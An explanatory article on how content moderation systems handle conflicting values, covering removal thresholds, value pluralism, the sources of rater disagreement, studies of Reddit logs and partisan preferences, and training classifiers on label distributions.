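# How to Represent Plural and Conflicting Values in Content Moderation Systems

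## Moderation decisions and the values they balance

Content moderation is the work of deciding whether a post stays visible, carries a warning label, reaches fewer people or comes down. Social networks, forums and news sites with comment sections all do it, and the largest increasingly automate it. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI did half of all content review by June 2026 at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and that the company expected that share to grow before the end of the year. The people affected by moderation decisions want different things. Some want to speak without a company's permission, some want to use an app without encountering abuse, and many want both.

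### From written policy to appeal

Moderation starts with a written policy. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans slurs, which it defines as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" against people because of a characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. People may still repeat a slur to condemn it or report on it, or use it to refer to themselves or in an empowering way, as long as their intention is clear. If the intention is unclear, Meta may remove the post, so the speaker bears the risk of being misunderstood.

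Platforms also have to decide which words count as slurs. Meta keeps a separate list for each "market", meaning a region or community. According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022), regional staff study how people use a word locally, what it means and how common it is on Meta's platforms. Several teams then take part in designating it a slur.

The next group is the raters, who read posts and record a verdict on each. Engineers use these verdicts to train a classifier, a program that predicts the verdict on a new post. At Meta, the staff who review live posts also serve as raters. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that they can make the final decision when the classifier has low confidence, and that the software learns from their decisions. So a reviewer who removes a reclaimed slur by mistake also slightly influences how the software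 treats similar posts later.

A classifier's output is typically a number between 0 and 1. The platform compares this score with a threshold, a cut-off of its own choosing, and acts when the score is higher. Discourse, which makes forum software, documents a simple case: a plug-in that sends drafts to Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer. If a draft scores above the site's threshold, the software asks the writer whether they are sure they want to post it. The site can also choose between a standard model and one that reacts only to severe toxicity. A message telling a friend "I love you man" with a swear word in the middle trips the standard model at its default settings and passes the severe one. (Sites that rely on the scorer will soon need another, since Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day.)

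The removal threshold reflects a value judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the score *p* is an accurate probability that a post breaks the rules. Let *r* be the harm of removing a post that follows the rules, and *k* the harm of keeping one that breaks them. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*r* for removing the post and *pk* for keeping it, so removal does less harm on average whenever *p* > *r*/(*r* + *k*). A platform that removes posts at 0.8 is acting as if wrongly removing a post were four times as bad as wrongly keeping one. At 0.5, it treats the two errors as equally bad. Engineers cannot infer *r* and *k* from the training data, so somebody has to choose them, knowingly or not.

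In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day and estimated that, excluding large spam attacks, one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. In 2025 it raised its thresholds for removing content, added further layers of review before some removals, and switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes. By the end of March 2025, mistakes in the United States had fallen by half, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Most kinds of violating content did not become more common, but the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta partly attributed to its work on reducing mistakes. Meta itself judges what counts as a mistake under its own policy, so these figures cannot show whether the policy struck the right balance.

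The classifier makes a prediction, and a separate system uses it to choose an action. At Meta, that system may delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer. Northeastern University's *Design*, part of a teaching guide on building values into technology, adds milder options: putting a warning label beside the post, putting a warning screen in front of it, or leaving it up but keeping it out of search results and feeds.

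Users who disagree with the outcome can appeal, and some appeals against Meta go on to the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions. The Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) decision covers five posts, only one of them in English, made between April and November 2025 by users in Greece, Germany, Ecuador, the United States and India. Each used a slur in a self-referential or friendly way. One promoted a podcast in which a drag queen described herself with a Greek slur for gay men. Another told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century revolutionary in India, whose name includes a caste term that Dalit communities have reclaimed. Meta removed all five posts and restored them once the Board raised them. These hand-picked cases show that reviewers and software misapply the exception for such uses, but not how often. The Board has asked Meta to publish accuracy audits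 that allow comparison across languages, but as of June 2026 Meta had not yet shared the data.

People disagree about whether more automation will help with posts like these. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised that people would still write the policies, train and check the models, and make the highest-stakes decisions. By November 2026, employees were telling the *Guardian* that the new systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that users found wrongful removals harder to reverse. Meta answered that on average its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 percent more violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports both sides. They could both be right, because common, easy cases dominate an average over all violations, and the systems could still do badly on rarer,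 harder cases such as a reclaimed slur in Greek or Hindi.

### Who has a stake, and in what

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition of values from design research as what people "consider important in life". Stakeholders are those whom a design choice affects. The paper covers the software that selects what each user sees and mostly leaves out moderation, but these definitions apply easily to moderation too.

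Speakers want free expression, and an explanation when their posts are removed. Targets of abuse want safety. Northeastern University's *Stakeholders and Values* points out that women, people of colour and LGBT people are likely targets of hateful posts, but also that hostile groups file false reports to silence them and that automated systems may be biased against them. Equality therefore gives a platform reasons both to remove more posts and to remove fewer. Truth is a separate value that matters to bystanders, including people who never use the platform, because they live with the results when false claims about vaccines or elections spread.

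Moderators have to look at the worst content, so their welfare also matters. Platform owners mostly want people to keep using the platform, but some also want it to be a particular kind of place, such as a "family friendly" one without pornography. States have varied interests, from democratic governments' interest in well-informed citizens to Thailand's ban on criticism of its monarchy. A single state can account for nearly all the content a platform restricts under local law. Meta restricted 84.6 million items on this basis in the second half of 2024, over 84 million of them under Indonesian rules on gambling content.

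Community identity is another value at stake, and it is easily overlooked. When members of a stigmatised group reclaim a word that others used against them, they are often building solidarity, but outsiders may hear only the insult. The Oversight Board faced this problem in a 2022 decision on reclaimed Arabic words (available on CYRILLA), which it framed as a conflict between "Voice" and "Dignity". It considered Voice, meaning free expression for members of a marginalised group, "of the utmost importance" in that case. Removing a reclaimed word restricts the speaker's expression, but the Board also accepted that encountering a slur, with no sign that the writer means well, can intimidate other people and make them post less.

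### Value pluralism and incommensurability

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values and that they do not all reduce to one. The opposing view, monism, holds that there is a single master value, perhaps total well-being, against which a platform could measure every decision. Pluralism's best-known defender is Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century philosopher and historian of ideas, who held that genuine values collide, even when nobody has misunderstood them. "Total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs," he wrote in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*. Similarly, complete freedom to post on a social network includes the freedom to drive other people away. Every choice among such values may bring a loss that nothing makes up for. Bernard Williams, in *Conflicts of values* (online edition 2012), credits Berlin with seeing that nobody can even conceive of a world that has got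 rid of all such conflicts without losing something of value.

Berlin went further and called values incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* interprets this to mean that no common measure determines the relative importance of two values in the abstract, and that no general rule settles their conflicts. He rejected rules like "safety always beats expression" and formulas that add up points for each value.

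Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, complains that philosophers have used the word "incommensurability" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". For moderation, the most useful distinction is between values that have no common unit and values that cannot be compared at all. Pluralists can accept that values lack a common unit and still compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) quotes Williams's example that people weigh aesthetic considerations against economic ones without turning both into a third thing. A moderator can likewise judge that a credible death threat matters more than its author's wish to vent, without measuring safety and expression in a common unit.

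Some cases are hard to settle even with that kind of judgment, and an example from Joseph Raz may help explain why. He imagined someone choosing between a good career as a lawyer and a good career as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a small pay rise would make the legal career better than the musical one. It does not seem to, so the careers are not equal, although neither is better. The same may be true of keeping a reclaimed slur and removing it. If one more reader enjoyed the post, keeping it would be slightly better than before, but that would hardly make it better than removing it.

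The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* surveys critics of the argument. Some think that one option is better or the two are equal, and that we just don't know which. Others think that "better" is vague. Like "bald", it has borderline cases, so it may be indeterminate whether one option is better than, worse than or equal to the other. Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but says they can be "on a par", a fourth relation that still allows a rational choice. If the problem is ignorance, a platform should gather more facts about the post and its readers. But if Chang or the vagueness theorists are right, a platform could have all the facts and still find no verdict that every careful judge must reach.

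Monists have a decent explanation for the feeling of loss. Thomas Hurka points out that even if pleasure is the only value, someone who gives ten units of it to one person instead of five to another can regret that the second person got nothing. Regret alone therefore does not prove pluralism. Designers of moderation systems can probably leave the dispute unsettled, because even if monism were true, users would still disagree about what the single value is, and a platform would still have no way to measure it.

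A pluralist can still judge some things to be wrong everywhere, and so can take down the death threat without agonising. Berlin contrasted pluralism with the attitude that moral differences are like preferring coffee black or white. He believed that human beings share a core of values, enough to condemn slavery anywhere, and he thought that "the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering".

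### Conflict within a person and conflict between people

Berlin observed that values clash within one person as well as between people. A rater who cares about both free expression and the people whom a slur wounds may hesitate over a post and then keep it, though on another day she might have removed it. Two other raters may have no such doubts. Both care about expression and safety, but one nearly always puts expression first and the other nearly always puts safety first. Extra time will not make them agree, because neither has overlooked anything.

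Indecision within raters and disagreement between them can look identical in a table of verdicts. An even split might come from a hundred people who were each almost undecided, or from two confident camps of fifty. To tell these apart, a platform has to ask raters for more than a verdict, such as how sure they are or what reasons they saw for the opposite verdict. The two cases also call for different remedies. A torn rater may welcome a warning label because it partly serves each value. Two confident camps may both reject the label as a bad compromise, and the platform then needs a procedure that the losing side can accept. Political philosophers study this problem under the name of reasonable disagreement.

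### What is recorded, how it becomes an action, and who chose

People who argue about moderation methods tend to conflate three questions: what the system records about disagreement, how it turns that record into an action, and who chose the method.

The record may hold one verdict per post, every rater's verdict, or verdicts along with the raters' backgrounds and reasons. A moderation system also needs a rule for turning that record into an action, and collecting better data cannot settle which rule to use. Different rules can produce opposite results from the same record. If 45 out of 100 raters would remove a post, a rule that follows the majority leaves it up, while a rule that requires only 40 votes for removal takes it down.

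The company usually makes these choices. Meta's staff decided in 2025 to require more confidence before removing posts, though people who post reclaimed slurs and people whom slurs hurt both had a stake in the change. Meta seeks feedback from regulators, outside experts and the Oversight Board, but it keeps the final decision. Northeastern University goes further, recommending that platforms define hate speech together with representatives of the groups it affects, and rejects the claim that a platform can be neutral. How a platform handles disagreement doesn't determine who makes the decisions. A platform could keep every rater's verdict and still let one executive set the threshold, or an elected panel of users could choose a crude majority vote.

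### A running example

In a hypothetical example, ten raters from two groups, A and B, judge whether a post should stay up. The post contains a slur that some of the people it targets have reclaimed.

| | Remove | Keep | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Group B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both groups | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Later sections apply each method to these ten judgments.

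## Telling value conflict from error and ambiguity

Four of the ten raters in the running example want the post removed, but their verdicts don't show why. One may have pressed the wrong button. Another may not know that the writer belongs to the group the slur targets. Asking the raters again would reveal the wrong button press, and showing them more of the conversation would supply the missing context. Neither would resolve the disagreement if the four care more than the other raters about readers who find the word threatening.

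Agreement scores cannot show whether raters disagree because of conflicting values, error or ambiguity. Kappa, a common score, corrects for agreement expected by chance. If raters agree on a share *a* of posts, and would agree on a share *c* by guessing, kappa is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), kappa was 0.50 when annotators sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. It averaged only 0.25 for spotting scams, even though annotators gave the same answer on more than 97 percent of tweets. Scams are rare, so chance agreement is high. Two people who each marked a random 2 percent of tweets as scams would agree 96 percent of the time. The low kappa is therefore not evidence that the annotators held conflicting values about fraud.

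### Four sources of disagreement

A slip is a judgment that the rater herself would not stand by, perhaps because she misread the post or was tired. A researcher can check for slips by showing her the same post again after she has had time to forget her answer. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends such checks because each rater should be consistent with herself even when raters' differing views lead them to disagree. The researchers knew of no earlier hate speech project that had tried this.

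A rater who is torn between two answers can switch from one to the other without making a mistake. Asking raters for their reasons helps distinguish this from error. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel et al., 2024) presents a dataset of labels and reasons for a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a reason for each label, then judged the pooled labels and reasons blind two months later. An annotator who rejects her own earlier reason probably made a mistake, while one who accepts good reasons for two opposite labels probably did not.

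Missing context means that raters lack information that would change their verdict, such as who is speaking to whom. A moderation team can test for this by giving raters the information and asking them again. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 volunteer Reddit moderators, and most said they regularly leave the queue of reported posts to check the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier moderation decisions. Raters who see only the text of a post can't do this. The test needs a control group that sees the same post again without added context, because some raters would change their answers on any second look. If 5 percent of the control group change their answers and 12 percent of raters who also see the conversation change theirs, context probably accounts for about 7 percentage points.

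Here, a rule is vague when raters understand the post in the same way but read the rule differently. The test is to rewrite the rule so that it settles the point, then ask the raters again. With clear cases and trained raters, disagreement can almost vanish. For *HateCheck* (2020), a set of test posts for hate speech classifiers, five trained annotators judged each of 3,901 cases and reached a kappa of 0.93. For *Hatemoji* (2021), a similar set about hate expressed with emoji, three annotators worked from long and prescriptive guidelines. The researchers reviewed the 289 cases (out of 3,930) that drew any disagreement or looked unrealistic, and interviewed the annotators to find out whether the case or the annotator was at fault. They replaced the 119 cases they judged ambiguous or unrealistic, and agreement on the final set was 0.85 on a related version of kappa. Both teams wanted clear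 cases and threw out unclear ones, so their scores don't measure how much ordinary disagreement a better rule would remove.

Value conflict is the disagreement that remains when raters agree on the facts, the meaning of the post and the wording of the rule. It is diagnosed by elimination, when remedies for error and ambiguity do not settle the matter. The diagnosis is always provisional, since a new fact might still bring the raters to agree, but their reasons can strengthen it. If one rater says that a word in the post will frighten strangers, another says that a group should be free to use its own words, and each accepts the other's point, they are probably weighing the same considerations differently.

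### One post through the four tests

Suppose the post in the running example is a birthday message that calls a friend by the slur. Suppose also that seven of the ten raters wanted the post removed at first, and that the 4–6 split was the final result.

| Votes to remove–keep | Group A | Group B | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | 5–3 | 2–0 | 7–3 |
| Second look, three weeks later | 4–4 | 2–0 | 6–4 |
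| With the conversation shown | 3–5 | 2–0 | 5–5 |
| With a clearer rule | 2–6 | 2–0 | 4–6 |

On the second look, one rater in group A realizes she confused the message with the post above it. The platform then shows the conversation, in which the friend laughs and replies with the same word, and a second rater switches to keeping the post. A third rater thought the platform's exception for people who use a slur "to refer to themselves" covered only the speaker. The platform explains that the exception also covers members of the group talking to each other, and she switches too.

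The four who still want the post removed accept that the message is friendly and that the rule allows it. They think the rule is wrong, because other members of the group will see the word in their feeds without knowing the writer. The other six think a platform should not police how a group uses its own words. This disagreement is a value conflict. The vote has moved from 7–3 for removal to 6–4 for keeping the post, although no one's values have changed.

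Whether raters agree also depends on which question the platform asks. All ten should now answer no to "Does this post break the rule?", but they split 4–6 on "Should this post stay up?" A platform that asks only the first question can therefore record full agreement among raters who disagree about what the rule should be. Policy staff also made a value choice when they clarified the rule, since they could just as easily have limited the exception to the speaker. Clarifying a rule sometimes ends a misunderstanding, but it can also move a value conflict from the raters to the rule's writers without resolving it.

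### Disputes in Reddit's moderation logs

Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators, many of whom also use bots that remove posts matching a pattern. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analyses five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, ending in November 2022. The logs contain 4.3 million approvals and removals by 783 people and 67 bots. The paper treats a comment and all the actions on it as one case, and counts the case as disputed if at least one moderator, human or bot, approved the comment and another removed it.

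Disputed cases contain 13.54 percent of all actions. The paper also describes this as one case in seven, but actions and cases are different units. Every disputed case has at least two actions, so at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or 8 percent, can be disputed cases. Moderators did not necessarily agree about the other 92 percent, because the log has only 4.3 million actions for 3.7 million comments, so most comments drew one action and have no second decision to compare it with.

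Much of the recorded dispute consists of people correcting software. Alipour and colleagues found that a bot acted first and a human last in 87 percent of disputed sequences. In 93 percent of those, the bot removed the comment and a human then approved it. One filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched its ban on transgender topics. Another filter, meant for racism, caught the joking self-description "europoor". A filter produces the same result each time it processes a comment, so rerunning it would never expose the mistake, but a person who reads the whole sentence sees it at once.

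Yet the paper also reports that 54 percent of the actions in disputed cases come from cases with only human moderators. The 87 percent is a share of sequences and the 54 percent a share of actions, so both could be true only if disputes between humans ran implausibly long. At most 8 percent of sequences involve no bot, and these would have to average at least 27 actions each to account for 54 percent of the actions. The paper does not reconcile the figures, so it is unclear how much of the dispute is between people.

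Even when one human moderator reverses another, the two may not hold different values. In 11,587 such pairs, the reversing moderator had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting novices, which may be right, but the log would look the same if senior moderators were imposing their preferences. Missing context may also explain some disputes. Among the minority of comments with recorded reasons, trolling makes up almost 10 percent of disputed cases, compared with 5 percent of undisputed ones, and whether a comment is trolling depends on an intention that its text may not reveal.

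The researchers also tested six language models on a balanced sample of 24,000 cases. Each model received the subreddit's name, description and rules along with the comment, and had to approve or remove it. The last action in the log counted as the correct answer. The models were graded by macro-F1, the average of one score for approvals and one for removals. Each score reflects how many of the model's decisions of that type were right and how many it missed. A perfect macro-F1 is 1, and a coin toss gets about 0.5 when both outcomes are equally common.

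| Type of case | Range across six models |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.58–0.61 |
| Disputed, at least one bot | 0.56–0.60 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.39–0.52 |
| Undisputed, at least one bot | 0.38–0.51 |

On disputes between humans, the models did about as well as chance. Alipour and colleagues conclude that such cases are intrinsically hard and that better models may not be enough. The results support this only in part. The models included small ones such as GPT-5 Mini and an eight-billion-parameter Llama, which are well behind the best systems of late 2026, and none saw the conversation around the comment. They did just as badly on undisputed cases involving bots, so a low score doesn't show that people disagree. But where two moderators really do have different values, a more capable model has no correct answer to find and can at best predict who will act last.

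These figures come only from active subreddits that had opted into public logging and had at least 250 disputed cases with each outcome. Most of these subreddits are political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, so the figures do not describe Reddit as a whole.

### Disagreement that survives agreement on the facts

Logs record what moderators did, but an experiment can hold the facts fixed and test whether people still disagree. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) reports one such experiment, run in the summer of 2021 with 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans. Each participant saw two political headlines, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other, each with a note that fact-checkers had found it false. The researchers wanted to separate a "fact gap" (disagreement about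 what is false) from "party promotion" (leaving up falsehoods that help one's own side) and a "preference gap" (disagreement over whether platforms should remove falsehoods at all).

The preference gap was by far the largest. Democrats wanted a false headline removed 69 percent of the time, and Republicans 34 percent. Republicans were equally likely to want a headline removed whichever party it suited. Democrats showed some party promotion, wanting to remove 75 percent of headlines that suited Republicans and 64 percent of those that suited their own party.

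Respondents did not always believe the fact-checkers, and rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate. Appel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only respondents who rated the headline inaccurate, and again with eight headlines that both parties on average disbelieved. Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want the headlines removed. People who accept a fact-check may be unusual in other ways, but the two analyses have different weaknesses and produced the same result.

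Some of the remaining gap could be factual. Appel and colleagues controlled only for beliefs about truth, but two people who agree that a headline is false can disagree about how much damage it will do. Kubin, von Sikorski and Gray, in *Political censorship feels acceptable when ideas seem harmful and false*, find that people censor material that seems harmful as well as false. Appel and colleagues also leave open whether the gap comes from deep values or from party leaders' cues. They cite research from about fifteen years earlier that found Democrats more protective of free speech than Republicans, which suggests that such preferences can change. Whether the gap comes from values or cues, a platform that has to act today faces the same conflict.

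Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, seem at first to have found the opposite. In December 2023 they described hateful posts to 3,357 Americans, randomly varying the target, the speaker and the severity, and asked respondents what they would do if they ran the platform. Democrats and Republicans were both more willing to remove posts against Black people and Jews than posts against white people, and both became stricter as the language grew more severe. The main exception was that only Democrats prioritized posts against Palestinians over posts against white people.

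Partisans misjudged this agreement. Democrats thought Republicans would remove more anti-white posts and fewer anti-Black posts than they actually would. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would act against antisemitic and anti-white posts.

The two studies are compatible because people can agree on which posts to remove first but disagree on where to stop. Solomon and colleagues found that Democrats were mostly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to act, whatever the post. If two people rank posts identically from 1 (mild) to 10 (severe), but one removes everything from 4 upwards and the other everything from 7 upwards, they disagree only about posts rated 4, 5 and 6. This is still a value conflict, but it is about how much harm justifies removal rather than whose suffering counts. A platform could therefore get broad support for which posts to deal with first, but much less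 for where to stop.

Respondents in that study judged descriptions that named the target and the type of language. Real posts don't come with such descriptions, so people who agree that dehumanising language is worse than incivility may still disagree about which posts are dehumanising. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real moderation by showing 2,622 Germans and Americans invented posts in 2019. Severity again had a strong effect, and respondents wanted some penalty for 84 percent of the most violent posts in the United States and 90 percent in Germany. Agreement fell quickly below that extreme. "Women should be punched in the face" needs little context, yet only about 60 percent of respondents found it very or extremely hateful, and no more than 52 percent wanted it deleted.

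Their results also show that some of the disagreement left after the first three tests comes from partisanship rather than principle. In the American sample, people were more tolerant of attacks by their own ideological side and harsher on attacks against it. A platform can check for this by swapping the parties in a post and asking raters to judge it again. A rater who removes an insult to liberals but keeps the same insult to conservatives is taking sides. The check works better for political parties than for groups such as a minority and a majority, which a rater may have a principled reason to treat differently.

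The most direct evidence that values matter comes from *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (2026). Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues asked 13,475 people in ten countries how they weigh free speech against the harm it might cause, then showed them a post that called people "filthy animals" who should be punished. Overall, 72 percent wanted the post removed or the account suspended. In every country, people who put preventing harm first were more likely to want this. The gap between respondents near the two ends of the scale ranged from 11 points in Slovakia to 30 in Sweden and the United States. Political ideology made no clear difference in Slovakia or South Africa. The question about values is similar to the question about the post, so the link is better evidence that people are consistent than of what causes their views. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen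 and Lee, 2026) similarly finds that demographic groups' demands for removal do not depend only on how toxic they find a comment.

### When disagreement is signal

Some researchers hold that systems should preserve disagreement between raters because it carries information. But a split vote reveals what people value only if the raters gave the verdicts they intended, had the same relevant information and answered the same question. Value conflict meets all three conditions, while disagreement caused by error or ambiguity fails at least one.

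| Source | Meant the verdict | Same information | Same question | What the split reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | No | Yes | Yes | How reliable the rating process is |
| Missing context | Yes | No | Yes | What raters need to see |
| Vague rule | Yes | Yes | No | Which wording to fix |
| Value conflict | Yes | Yes | Yes | How these raters' values divide |

So the claim is true in the weak sense that a platform can learn about tired raters or a confusing button even from raters' mistakes, but it is false if it means that every disagreement reflects a conflict of values.

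Treating raters' mistakes as value judgments makes small minorities look larger than they are. If a share *s* of raters want a post removed, and each rater mistakenly records the opposite view with probability *e*, the expected recorded share is *s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*e*. When *s* and *e* are both 5 percent, this comes to 9.5 percent, nearly twice the true share. Hiring more raters does not fix this, because they make mistakes too. The problem gets worse when a platform gives dissenters special weight. Suppose that, to protect minorities, it removes any post that at least one of ten raters objects to. If all ten want a post to stay and each has an independent 5 percent chance of making a mistake, the platform will still remove it about 40 percent of the time.

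Repeated mistakes are worse than isolated ones because they look like convictions. A system that learned "both sides" of every dispute from the Reddit logs would treat the filter that flagged "entrenched" as a moderator with strict and very consistent views. Munzert and colleagues found a subtler distortion in their survey. Respondents rated the first post they saw as more hateful than later ones, but became more willing to delete posts as the survey went on, so their judgments depended partly on the order of the posts.

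Treating value conflict as error also does harm. *Hatemoji* reasonably replaced ambiguous cases because it needed a test with clear answers, but a platform that cleaned its training data the same way would delete its evidence of where users disagree. Running four tests on every post is impractical, but the platform could run them on a random sample of split votes and estimate how many come from each source. If most of the splits disappear once raters see the conversation, the platform should change what it shows raters before it changes how it counts their votes.

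## Single labels and distributions of labels

Most moderation datasets would give the running example a single label, "keep", because six of the ten raters wanted the post to stay up. The dataset would not show that the other four disagreed. A label distribution records the share of raters who gave each verdict, here 60 percent "keep" and 40 percent "remove". Researchers often call a single label a hard label and a label distribution a soft label.

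### When a majority is likely to be right

The best argument for the majority label is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Jury Theorems*. It assumes that raters choose between two options, that each rater is more likely than not to pick the correct one, and that raters make their mistakes independently. If so, the majority is more likely to be right than a single rater, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

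Suppose three raters are each independently right 70 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With eleven such raters, the majority is right 92 percent of the time. A platform that wants to know whether a post contains somebody's home address should therefore take the majority's answer and treat an occasional dissent as a mistake.

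In practice, raters often make the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Missing context is enough to produce this pattern. For example, raters might be right 80 percent of the time on four posts in five, but only 30 percent of the time on the fifth, where a hidden earlier message makes a joke look like a threat. Each rater is then right 70 percent of the time overall, and a majority of three is right 76 percent of the time. Even a very large crowd is right no more than 80 percent of the time, because it misjudges every misleading post.

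Value conflict undermines the competence assumption. Competence is the probability of picking the correct answer, so it is defined only if a correct answer exists independently of the vote. The raters in the running example agree about the facts and the rule. If keeping the post and removing it are "on a par", in Chang's phrase, neither side is mistaken, and a majority vote has no error to correct. Someone who believes in moral facts can insist that a correct answer exists, but still needs a reason to think that raters usually find it. If each of three raters were right only 40 percent of the time, their majority would be right 35 percent of the time.

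The theorem does apply when the question is what most users want. If 60 percent of users would keep a post, one randomly chosen user has a 60 percent chance of siding with most users, and the majority of eleven randomly chosen users has a 75 percent chance. But a platform that relies on this has already decided that the wishes of most users should settle the matter. That could be a fair way to decide, but the platform would have to justify it with a theory of voting rather than an appeal to accuracy.

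### What a classifier learns from each record

Engineers commonly train classifiers to minimise log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If *t* is the target for a post and *q* is the classifier's prediction, both between 0 (keep) and 1 (remove), the loss is

−*t* ln *q* − (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *q*).

When the majority label is the target, *t* is 0 for the running example, so the loss is −ln(1 − *q*) and the best prediction is 0. When the distribution is the target, *t* is 0.4. The loss is lowest where its derivative, −*t*/*q* + (1 − *t*)/(1 − *q*), equals zero, which happens at *q* = *t*, so the best prediction is 0.4. Engineers can get the same result by treating the ten verdicts as separate examples, because the average of the ten losses is the same formula with *t* = 0.4.

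A real classifier gives similar posts similar scores rather than memorising each one, so a score learned from majority labels is roughly the share of similar posts that a majority voted to remove. Suppose 40 percent of users would remove every post of a certain kind, and eleven randomly chosen users judge each one. By chance, a majority will vote to remove about 25 percent of these posts, so the classifier learns a score of about 0.25. With 101 raters per post, it would learn about 0.02. Adding raters therefore makes the score predict the majority's verdict more accurately, but makes it less useful for estimating how many people disagree with that verdict.

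If the platform removes only posts that score above 0.5, recording the distribution does not by itself change what happens to the post. The platform would keep it whether the prediction was 0, 0.02, 0.25 or 0.4. The platform also needs a rule that uses the extra information, such as removing posts that score above 0.3 or putting a warning label on those between 0.3 and 0.7.

The platform cannot take these cut-offs from the earlier formula, *r*/(*r* + *k*), because that formula applies to the probability that a post breaks the rules, not to the share of raters who would remove it. In the running example, all ten raters agree that the post follows the rules, yet 40 percent would still remove it. If the platform put that share into the formula, it would be deciding to treat objections from 40 percent of raters as a 40 percent chance of harm.

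Training on distributions may still help a platform that keeps its threshold at 0.5. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites research in which capturing disagreement improved models' performance and their calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. A better classifier will move some posts across the threshold, but only because it predicts the majority's judgment more accurately, which does not in itself benefit the outvoted raters.

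### Scoring a classifier against individual raters

By 2021, toxicity classifiers scored very well on standard tests but still drew complaints about obvious mistakes. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that this was partly because the tests compared each prediction with a majority label and ignored annotators who chose a different one.

The usual metric was ROC AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

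Gordon and colleagues wanted to compare each decision with individual raters' opinions, without counting raters' mistakes as opinions. They define a rater's "primary label" as the answer she would give most often if she judged the same post many times without remembering her earlier answers. Their method has four steps, illustrated here with a comment that six raters called toxic and four did not.

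1. Estimate how often raters depart from their primary label. If this happens with probability *f*, a rater who sees the same comment twice will contradict herself with probability *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), so *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*))/2. The dataset had 1.8 million comments and 100,696 repeat judgments. For comments with about this level of disagreement, raters contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, which makes *f* about 0.176.
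2. Take the estimated departures out of the distribution. For this comment, the method attributes 54 percent of judgments to people whose settled answer is "toxic" and 28 percent to people whose settled answer is "not toxic", and discards the other 18 percent. The 60–40 split becomes roughly 66–34.
3. Draw ten judgments at random for each comment from the adjusted distribution, to make a new test set.
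4. Score the classifier against all ten, instead of against one majority label.

On the toxicity task, performance fell from 0.95 to 0.73, but these scores come from different classifiers. The 0.95 was the best published score against majority labels. The 0.73 was the score of a hypothetical "oracle" that predicts every majority label correctly and would get a perfect 1 on the standard test. A real classifier from the period fell from 0.973 to 0.726. The oracle's main weakness was that it caught only 49 percent of the "toxic" judgments, since many came from outvoted raters. Choosing the right meaning of a word in a sentence leaves less room for opinion, and on that task the oracle agreed with 99.7 percent of individual judgments.

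The exact size of the drop is uncertain. When Gordon and colleagues estimated slips from patterns across raters instead of from repeat judgments, the oracle's score was 0.81. They also checked the method on 577 comments that some raters had judged at least three times, treating each rater's most common answer as her primary label. The adjustment brought ROC AUC about 36 percent closer to the score based on those answers, and accuracy about 27 percent closer, so it seems to correct in the right direction but by far too little.

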